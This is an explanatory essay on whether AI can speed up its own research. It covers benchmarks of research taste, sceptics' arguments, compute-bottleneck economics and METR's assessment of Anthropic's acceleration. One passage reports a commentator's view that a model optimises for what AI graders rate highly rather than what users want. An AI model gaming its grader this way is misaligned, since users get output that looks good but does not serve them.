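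The models were also worse than the experts at telling whether a change had helped, an ability Minsky had required. The experts with the strongest runs first measured how much the score varied between identical experiments, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it had less basis for distinguishing real improvements from chance.

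Jaffe and Sherburn looked for original ideas by having a model compare 540 of the submitted solutions with the published literature. Most used known methods or combined them, and some modified a component. None contained a newly invented component, but neither did any of the human solutions, so the test doesn't show that people are more inventive. Forty hours on one GPU may be too little to produce an invention such as Muon, the training method that came out of the NanoGPT speedrun.

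### Judging work that has no automatic check

TasteVal gives the model a problem and a score to improve. A research leader also has to decide which problems are worth working on, often years before anyone can tell whether the choice was right. An AI would have this ability if its choices turned out at least as well as those of experienced researchers. Because that takes so long to find out, researchers have so far compared AI judgements with expert opinion.

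*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether a model, shown two proposals for AI safety experiments, can choose the one that experienced researchers preferred. A Claude model wrote the proposals, and the researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers felt strongly confident.

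Claude Fable 5 had the best result, agreeing with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The test was small, so each result has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and almost all the models scored too close to 50 to be distinguished from guessing. These included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would agree with the preferred answers 77 per cent of the time.

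The human figure is somewhat too favourable to the researchers, who agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time before the discussions. When a reader raised this in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one of the study's authors accepted that a fairer conclusion would compare the models with pairs of researchers who had talked the proposals over. Fable 5 also did better, at 69 per cent, on 74 pairs of proposals in which the two answered different questions.

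AI can beat experts at choosing experiments yet do little better than a coin toss at judging proposals, partly because the two tests provide different feedback. In TasteVal, a poor idea uses only a few hours of GPU time, and the model can try another after receiving its score. In TASTE, the model makes a single judgement and gets no information about how the research would have turned out. The standards also differ. TasteVal rewards a better result, while TASTE rewards agreement with people, so a model that identified a flaw the experts had missed would lose marks in TASTE.

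One experiment suggests how much feedback matters. On four of their tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and all the scores from the Researcher. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the comparison put the models at a disadvantage because the experts had been able to see their own scores. Both models sensibly built their own test sets in almost every run, but Opus 4.5's often predicted the real score poorly.

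Much therefore depends on whether skill gained on work that a computer can check carries over to work it can't. *TASTE* predicts that companies will keep improving AI on research with clear scores, but treats it as uncertain how much this will help elsewhere. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one writer's impression, but it is the failure one would expect if training used automatic grades in place of human judgement.

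### Ordinary work

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and over decades. After a method is invented, people have to build products with it, and organisations have to change how they work before the products are much use. Much of the knowledge a job requires is also unwritten. An AI could acquire it only by doing the job, and where mistakes are dangerous, people will let it do so only gradually. They therefore think the outside world limits how fast AI can gain useful abilities, however quickly its benchmark scores rise.

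If AI could do ordinary professional work to an employer's standard without people having to correct it, that would be a sign that the critics were wrong. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that rank highest on its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between benchmark scores and usefulness.

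Their argument is weaker against the software loop than against a sudden transformation of the economy. An AI company that uses its own models for research is its own customer, so it doesn't have to persuade a hospital or a regulator to accept them, and a failed experiment usually wastes only computing time. AI could therefore speed up AI research well before it changes most other work.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) counts Narayanan among the "responsible" sceptics, who accept that AI is improving rapidly but doubt that superintelligence will soon transform the world. Williams broadly sympathises with them. He thinks their best arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower, and its results more uneven, than enthusiasts expect. On this view, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about how fast AI can improve itself and gives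 no reason to think that it never can.

### What is the "self"?

Yampolskiy had asked what remains of a system that replaces most of its own code. In November 2026, Salvaggio asked where the "self" in self-improvement gets its judgement. Every improvement loop needs a signal that separates better from worse, and a way to correct that signal when it is wrong. In programming and mathematics, a computer can supply the signal by checking answers, and companies have trained models this way with great success. This doesn't mean AI can supply equally good signals for the rest of AI research. Agents with the same training may also converge on the same ideas, which Salvaggio compares to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker.

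By this standard, a group of agents would count as self-improving if it could choose its own questions, recognise a dead end and change direction without a person stepping in. Salvaggio describes a study from the summer of 2026 in which agents received research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The people who wrote the papers graded the agents' work. The agents could set up an experiment, but they made poor use of feedback and persisted with approaches that had clearly failed.

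His comparison fits a sealed system best, but AI companies aren't sealed, because their staff bring in new data, tools and ideas. Acceleration can be self-sustaining with a fixed number of staff, so people could keep supplying the judgement as long as the amount needed didn't keep growing. If every thousand extra experiments needed another person to interpret them, the number of people would limit the acceleration.

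| Claimed gap | Who claimed it, and when | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A deep science of cognition | Allen and Greaves, 2011 | Overtaken, since developers built language models without one |
| Models of the world | LeCun, 2022 | Overtaken for unfamiliar games; open for the physical world |
| Reliable generalisation | Marcus, since the 1990s | Much reduced on unfamiliar puzzles; still a problem in long projects |
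| Learning on the job | Patel, 2025 | Partly closed by notes and searchable records, though weights stay fixed during the work |
| Choosing experiments | Many of those interviewed by Field and colleagues, 2025 | The best model beats experts on tasks with quick, clear scores |
| Judging ideas without an automatic check | Some of those interviewed by Field and colleagues, 2025 | Open; most models score near chance on a small test |
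| Unwritten knowledge gained from real work | Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Open for ordinary jobs; less of an obstacle in AI research |
| An independent source of judgement and new ideas | Salvaggio, 2026 | Open; models can build their own tests, but of uneven quality |

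## Do diminishing returns or scarce computing power stop the loop?

Even AIs with every ability that research requires might not cause an intelligence explosion. Each improvement could be harder to make than the last, or the AIs could have too little computing power to test their ideas. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues this in detail in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He accepts, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence, and objects only to claims about how fast it would grow after that.

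### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad argues against the claim that self-improving AI will grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. In one of Bostrom's models, an AI's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence, because fast growth often stops. For example, a model published in 1960 extrapolated the accelerating growth of the world's population to an infinite population by 2026. By 2019, the United Nations expected the population to level off at about 11 billion.

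This argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects growth to accelerate through many rounds of self-improvement. It is weaker against predictions of a shorter burst, such as a decade of progress in one year. Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge".

His second reason is that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easiest fish first. The number of new drugs that American regulators approved per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent, so each dollar bought about half as much growth.

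AI may also be unable to speed up some steps of research, which would limit the pace of the whole process, as in Tadepalli's model. Thorstad expects such bottlenecks in software, where some algorithms may already be close to the best possible, and in hardware, where people have to mine materials and build factories. He first claims that a single bottleneck is enough to "slow" growth, but in his summary he claims that it is enough to "halt" an explosion. A limited speed-up is not a halt, and it could still be large.

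Physical limits are his fourth reason. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if engineers push too much power through them, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Limits like these must stop growth in AI at some point, but we can't tell from them how far away that point is.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence rises more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reserves, exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and he finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. A blog post from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP) applies the same idea to self-improvement. If the speed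 of improvement rises only with the logarithm of intelligence, growth is barely faster than linear. An AI whose intelligence starts at 2.7 would reach 26 after ten years and 64 after twenty.

This last argument depends heavily on the choice of scale, because steady Elo gains in chess look exponential when measured in odds. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that shows consistent exponential growth. METR's time horizon is now a candidate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that it doubled about every seven months at first and about every three months since 2024. The recent pace is sixteenfold a year, faster than the tenfold that Genewein and colleagues estimated for effective compute. The time horizon is an imperfect measure, but it shows that ability need not grow more slowly than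 computing.

### When falling research productivity slows growth

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found research effort rising and research productivity falling sharply in many industries, products and firms. In its main example, keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. With the original number of researchers, a doubling that once took two years would have taken about 36 years.

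With a fixed workforce, falling productivity means slower growth. The chip industry avoided a slowdown by hiring more people. An AI company could instead run more AI researchers as its software became more efficient.

Thorstad dates the eighteenfold rise in the number of researchers needed to sustain Moore's law to 1971–2014, long enough for about 21 doublings. Each doubling therefore needed roughly 14 per cent more researchers than the one before. If AI software followed the same pattern, AI did all the research, and doubling the number of AIs doubled the speed of research, then each doubling of efficiency would double the workforce but raise the work needed for the next doubling by only 14 per cent. The next doubling would then take 57 per cent as long. Progress would fade only if each doubling needed more than twice as much work as the last.

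Thorstad responds to this kind of argument by saying that the difficulty lies in the problem itself, so AI researchers will face it too. That is true, but progress also depends on how many researchers work on it. He adds that even a small decline in productivity becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement. A growing workforce compounds over the same rounds, so the outcome depends on whether the workforce grows faster than productivity falls.

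The 14 per cent figure is not an estimate for AI. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by spending, which paid for equipment as well as people. A company that multiplied its AI researchers but bought no new computers would get less from them. The comparison shows only that the loop could accelerate even if research productivity fell sharply.

### Thorstad's objections to Chalmers and Bostrom

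Chalmers's proportionality thesis ties gains in design ability to gains in intelligence. As evidence, he compared the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that a fairly small advantage in design ability made the difference between inventing the computer and inventing nothing important.

Thorstad objects that Turing worked at the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so his case doesn't show that the thesis would hold after many rounds of self-improvement. He also objects that Chalmers's example treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing. Some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and it is not obvious that his machines could design anything. Both objections are sound, but they remove Chalmers's evidence for the thesis without showing that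 it is false.

Bostrom gave several reasons to expect low recalcitrance, meaning that AI would be easy to improve. Thorstad considers some of them plausible but too modest. For example, an AI could read the whole Library of Congress or run on better hardware, but nothing suggests that this would make it superintelligent. Others, such as the possibility that AI lacks only one clever insight, seem to him to restate the hope of an explosion without supporting it.

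Thorstad's most important objection concerns Moore's law, on which Bostrom based the assumption that produces a vertical asymptote. Bostrom supposed that roughly constant effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months, so that each unit of capacity was easier to add than the last. Thorstad replies that the effort rose eighteenfold and that intelligence did not keep pace with hardware.

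The first of these corrections matters less than it seems to, because Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort needed for each unit of improvement, not for each doubling. In 2014 a doubling added about three million times as many units as in 1971, for 18 times the effort, so by this measure chips had become far easier to improve. With the corrected figure, the growth exponent in Bostrom's model falls from 2 to about 1.8, which still gives a vertical asymptote. The second correction is more damaging, because if intelligence doesn't rise in proportion to hardware, the history of chips is poor evidence about how hard intelligence is to improve.

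### Chollet and the self-improving civilisation

François Chollet, who created the Keras software library for neural networks, made a broader argument in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky quoted much of it in a point-by-point response, MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), where MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Chollet's argument goes roughly like this:

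1. Intelligence is skill at particular problems, in a particular body and environment. No mind is intelligent in general.
2. Improving a brain without improving its surroundings therefore achieves little. People with exceptional IQs don't take over the world.
3. Most human problem-solving ability lies outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions. This larger system, civilisation, has been improving itself recursively for a long time.
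4. When one part of such a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks. Science, for instance, uses exponentially more resources to make roughly linear progress.
5. AI will join this process without changing its pace.

Chollet supports the first step with the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no method beats chance when averaged over every possible problem. Yudkowsky points out that most of those possible problems contain no pattern, while the real world is full of patterns. Human brains evolved on Earth and still work on the Moon. A weaker version of the first step still holds, because any mind needs some experience of a problem, though it may not need much. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed human knowledge of Go after three days of learning by playing against itself.

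The second step is weak too. Human brains are all much alike, so the limits of the best human minds are poor evidence about other kinds of minds, just as the limits of the most gifted chimpanzee are poor evidence about what people can build.

The third step holds. Companies improve AI with large numbers of people, computers and earlier discoveries, and any realistic account of the loop has to include them. Much of the fourth step holds too. Chollet argued that physics advanced no further between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950, and Yudkowsky broadly agreed, though he blamed human bureaucracy. Chollet overreached when he claimed that no complex real system grows exponentially. Yudkowsky answered that the world economy has. This refutes the general rule but not the narrower claim about science, since the economy may have grown only because people kept adding researchers.

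The last step doesn't follow from the others. Civilisation's loop has run as fast as people could train more researchers. If a company can copy AI researchers in minutes, the loop's past pace is a poor guide to its future pace.

Chollet had tried to explain the linear progress of science five years earlier, in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). He simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers entered one at a time, and each made the best discoveries they could with the effort they had. On average, the first researcher contributed 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. He then imagined an AI that works faster with everything it learns, while each discovery is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. The AI's rate of progress eventually falls towards zero.

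That result follows from assuming that there is a limited amount to discover. If each discovery is worth 1 per cent less than the last, all of them together are worth 100 times the first. But in the same model, progress speeds up until the AI has found half of that total. Chollet recognised that growth could look exponential at first if there were enough large discoveries to make. His model therefore allows for an intelligence explosion that ends. The size of the explosion would depend on how much is left to discover, which the model doesn't estimate.

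### Can thinking replace experiments?

Computing power is likely to be an AI company's next bottleneck. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could generate about ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, and that a model needs about 500,000 to do a day of a researcher's work. If AI reached expert level without costing more to run, the company could have the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers, so if the number of machines for experiments stayed the same, each AI would get less than a thousandth of the computing power a human researcher has for experiments today.

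The AIs might cope with scarce compute by thinking harder, choosing better experiments and running smaller ones. If they can't, most of them will spend their time waiting for machines. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. Extra labour can make up for missing compute if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1, extra labour helps less and less, and research effort approaches a ceiling.

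The table shows how much a company's total research effort would grow if it had 100 or 10,000 times as much labour but the same compute for experiments. It assumes that labour and compute have equal weight at the start.

| Elasticity of substitution | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times | 3,200 times | None |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times | None |
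| 0.89 | 7 times | 30 times | About 325 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No change | No change | No growth |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, using 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, wages rose and computing became much cheaper. If labour and compute can easily replace each other, companies should have responded by using much more compute per employee. They did, which gave an estimated elasticity of 2.58.

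Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. As models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. Progress would then depend on how many experiments a company can run at close to full size, and these have become more expensive. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra AI researchers achieve nothing without extra machines.

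The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had one figure for how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, with a third as much used for research as for training, and they applied it to every company and year. This assumes that the number of full-size experiments never changed, which makes the second estimate especially doubtful. The first estimate is also insecure, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the dividing line, when they calculated the price of compute another way.

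Whitfill and Wu conclude that if the elasticity is below 1, a software-only explosion requires ideas to get easier to find over time. They consider this implausible because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI. But by "explosion" they mean growth that accelerates without limit. As the table shows, an elasticity of 0.89 still allows a very large increase in research effort before the ceiling matters. The research organisation Epoch AI made a similar point in a passage in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. Epoch expects an acceleration to last only until compute runs short, but says that nobody has a good estimate of how long that would take.

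### Improvements that only work at large scale

Much depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence that the most valuable improvements are hard to recognise in such experiments. They took an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the algorithms responsible.

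They took a small language model and reversed its improvements one at a time, measuring how much extra compute it then needed to predict text equally well. Most improvements had each saved less than half the compute. All of them together, including the change of architecture, had made training only 7.9 times more efficient. Adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested brought the total gain to less than 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

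Gundlach and colleagues then compared architectures at several sizes. Today's language models use the Transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending this trend to 2023 training budgets gives a 352-fold gap. A better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more data contributed another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold progress that the researchers could explain.

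If this is right, a software loop with fixed compute faces two difficulties. Some of the apparent progress in algorithms came from using ever larger computers, so researchers limited to today's computers would make slower progress than the historical figures suggest. And an improvement as important as the Transformer might look unremarkable in a small test, so AIs with little compute could overlook it. The findings don't rule out large gains, though, because a company that already owns huge data centres could use a new architecture at full scale as soon as somebody found it.

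The figure of 352 comes from a long extrapolation, because the biggest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million weights, thousands of times fewer than the leading models of 2023. They also left out changes to training data and the later training methods that teach models to reason.

### Is algorithmic progress really data progress?

Forecasters often estimate algorithmic progress by taking the total improvement in AI, subtracting the part that more compute explains, and attributing the rest to algorithms. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of this remainder comes from better training data. He was fairly sure of this from experience but presented no detailed evidence, calling the argument "theoretically just vibes". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also says better data could explain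 most software progress.

The measurements so far neither confirm nor refute this. According to one large comparison that Gundlach and colleagues cite, most older collections of web text are within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency, though the creators of a newer collection reported a tenfold gain. These factors are too small to account for most of a 22,000-fold improvement. But researchers usually measure efficiency by how well a model predicts text, and the score depends on the text chosen for the test. Data that teaches a model to write programs or solve problems could improve efficiency much more than such a test shows.

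If Millidge is right, the effect on the loop depends on where the better data comes from. AI can filter web pages, write practice problems and check the answers, so a larger AI workforce would speed up this work. It can't invent the results of laboratory experiments or the unwritten knowledge of people in other professions. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, automatic checks already make up for the shortage of text. Computers can check many tasks in AI research too, but progress in biology may have to wait for slower and more expensive tests. The research loop could therefore continue despite a shortage of data, while AI improved more slowly at other things.

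### How defenders of the loop reply

In Eth and Davidson's model, from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the loop is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. The first AI that can fully automate AI development might then lead to dramatically more advanced systems within months, even with fixed compute. Eth and Davidson accept that scarce compute for experiments and months-long training runs would slow progress, but they think there are plausible ways around both.

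Eth and Davidson also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, which quantifies diminishing returns using Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates of the return to R&D in three areas of AI research. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, and any value above 1 means that progress accelerates once AI does all the research. If the return stayed at that level and nothing else ran short, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. The first doubling of efficiency would take 4.5 months, and each later doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the one before.

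These estimates are very uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90 per cent range includes values below 1. In addition, λ, the exponent for duplicated work in Jones's model, should be at most 1, but the calculation uses an average of 1.40, which would mean that doubling the staff multiplies the speed of progress by 2.6. One likely explanation is that the estimates of researchers' contribution include gains that came from the rapid growth of compute over the same years. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this problem would make the return look too high. The return could also look too low because most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run.

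If compute supplies about two-thirds of the input to research and labour a third, doubling the AI workforce alone raises the total input by only 26 per cent. According to a summary of Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, this split cuts the return to R&D about threefold, to below 1. Dividing the central estimates of 1.2 and 1.9 by three gives 0.4 and 0.6. The loop would then fade even though labour and compute could partly replace each other, as in the second row of the table.

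Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on compute as mixed, but give several reasons why a shortage might not stop the loop. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from much smaller runs, and AI might learn to do this better. It might also favour methods that need less compute, or find improvements by reasoning alone. More efficient training would not be enough by itself if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as an AI company's main training run. The company would use the more efficient methods in the main run too, so it would still have enough compute for only the same number of experiments of that size.

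In 2017 Yudkowsky guessed that researchers who thought a thousand times faster might make progress 50 times faster, because they would have to settle for smaller experiments. His guess illustrates how a bottleneck can remove most of a speedup and still leave progress much faster than before.

On tasks that AI can't yet do, Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Davidson and three co-authors, which covers both hardware and software. It found that an explosion is possible in principle if AI takes over research in both quickly enough, even though some tasks are hard to automate. This result comes from a model, and nobody yet has data on which tasks will take longest to automate. There is also no direct evidence on how much training runs, which can take three months or more, would slow the loop. Companies can keep improving a finished model with further training, but it is unclear by how much.

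Diminishing returns alone are therefore a weak reason to expect the loop to fail, since a workforce that copies itself may grow fast enough to offset them. Scarce compute is a stronger reason, because copying AI researchers doesn't add machines for their experiments. The existing data are not enough to determine whether scarce compute would stop the loop.

### Experiments that could decide it

The disagreement has lasted partly because researchers rely on historical data, in which staff, compute, algorithms and training data all improved together. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, propose experiments to separate their effects.

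Researchers could isolate the role of data by training models with old and new algorithms on old and new collections of text, in all four combinations, and seeing which change helped more. If most of the gain came from the newer text, estimates of the return to R&D would need to include the people who produce and select data, as well as those who design algorithms.

Another experiment would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets. If teams with a tenth of the usual compute made almost as much progress as the others, thinking could largely replace experiments. If their progress fell by nearly nine-tenths, a larger AI workforce would soon be limited by a shortage of compute. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials to measure the elasticity.

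Ho and Whitfill's third proposal is to study how improvements behave at different scales. This would test Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation and show how small an experiment can be before its results become misleading. Such studies are expensive because their largest models have to be close in size to those that companies use.

AI companies already have some of the missing evidence. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. With those figures, economists could estimate the elasticity from each company's own spending, instead of applying one company's ratio from a single year to all of them.

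## How strong is the feedback loop in AI research today?

In autumn 2026, Anthropic showed METR, an outside group, some of the evidence that AI companies usually keep to themselves. The resulting paper, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the best public evidence so far on how much AI speeds up AI research. Its main weakness is that the public can't see most of what METR saw.

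### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR saw results for unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves.

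METR measured Anthropic's progress with AECI, the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since October 2025, its models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considered evidence it couldn't publish, and judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

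That interval leaves out uncertainty about how to analyse the data. When METR tried other methods, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and it fell to 1.4 with models from all developers included. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the acceleration. It also suggested that other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case 1.4 could be misleading.

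All these figures are for well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. METR acknowledges that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. It thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025, when the pace first picked up. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it found no shortage of compute or data holding Anthropic back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns. These findings count against the view that scarce compute stops the loop almost as soon as it starts. But a company with enough machines for twice the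 usual pace might still run short at ten times.

METR understood that AI still needed human help to make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers, however, described "signs of life" suggesting that AI might soon make such contributions without that help.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks, according to Bot Mutiny. It also includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI is behind most of the acceleration, so nobody outside can check the 80 per cent figure. METR had seen the evidence, but wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and its own team disagreed on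 some points.

At least Anthropic had not been promoting METR's conclusion. In August, the company had said that AI made its research significantly faster but did not yet double its speed (Benzinga, 2026). The private version of the same document was less definite: *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

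### Could something else explain the faster pace?

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that Anthropic's recent speedup may have come from training models to reason at length before answering, as OpenAI's did a year earlier, rather than from AI coding agents. The ECI scores of the best models began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced its reasoning models. Only OpenAI sped up then, and Anthropic's scores didn't begin to rise about twice as fast until late 2025. If coding agents had given the whole field a second boost, the best models should now be improving at four times the original pace, but they aren't, and each company has sped up only once.

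This would help explain why METR's figure fell to 1.4 when it included other developers, since OpenAI was already moving at the faster pace for much of the comparison period. It also fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. But nostalgebraist's explanation doesn't account for the evidence that METR saw and couldn't publish. A better training method would make the line steeper but leave it straight, while a feedback loop that was getting stronger would keep bending it upwards. One year of scores from a handful of models is too little to distinguish the two explanations.

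A single large improvement may also account for part of the change. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used Claude to redraw METR's graph in several ways. A jump when Anthropic moved to its larger Mythos models, plus a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fitted the data well. dprkay accepted that a jump alone could not explain METR's results.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, raised a similar possibility in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* when Mythos was new. He noted that the model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested that it was about five times larger. An unusually big training run might have brought future progress forward without any change in the pace of research. METR could rule out faster growth in compute as the cause because it had access to Anthropic's training compute figures.

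Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and investment. But in an interview that The News International reported in November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

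These statements need not conflict. In Ord's broad sense of the term, recursive self-improvement can be important without making progress faster than before, because it may only offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The company's index is stronger evidence about pace than a remark in an interview. If Google DeepMind and METR are both right, the loop had different effects at the two companies in 2026.

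### What the uplift figures measure

Google DeepMind's report also shows that AI can write most of a company's code without noticeably speeding up its progress. Discussions of the feedback loop often mix up the share of code AI writes, the amount of code people produce, how much faster people feel they work, and how fast the models improve.

At Anthropic, Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that engineers merge into the company's software, according to Tom's Hardware. Suppose an engineer used to spend half of each week writing code and the other half on meetings, design and checking results. If AI wrote all the code instantly, the engineer could finish at most twice as many projects, because each project would still need the other work. Engineers also use AI to write some code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. For these reasons, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation,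 has guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code.

Scores on a single skill can be an even worse guide to the pace of research. Anthropic regularly asks its new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The speedup grew about seventeenfold in eleven months, during a period when METR estimates the company's overall progress roughly doubled in speed.

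People can badly misjudge how much AI helps them, as METR found in a 2025 trial. It recruited experienced open-source developers and randomly decided, for each of their tasks, whether they could use AI. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they took about 20 per cent longer when they could use it. The tools date from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's agents. The developers' misjudgment is still a good reason to be cautious about self-reports.

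Later surveys have produced much larger numbers. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey from May 2026 in which technical workers put their gain at between 1.4 and 2 times. At Anthropic, the median researcher reported working twice as fast with Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and the average for Mythos Preview in April was four times. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that staff were informally reporting about twelve times by November. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions.

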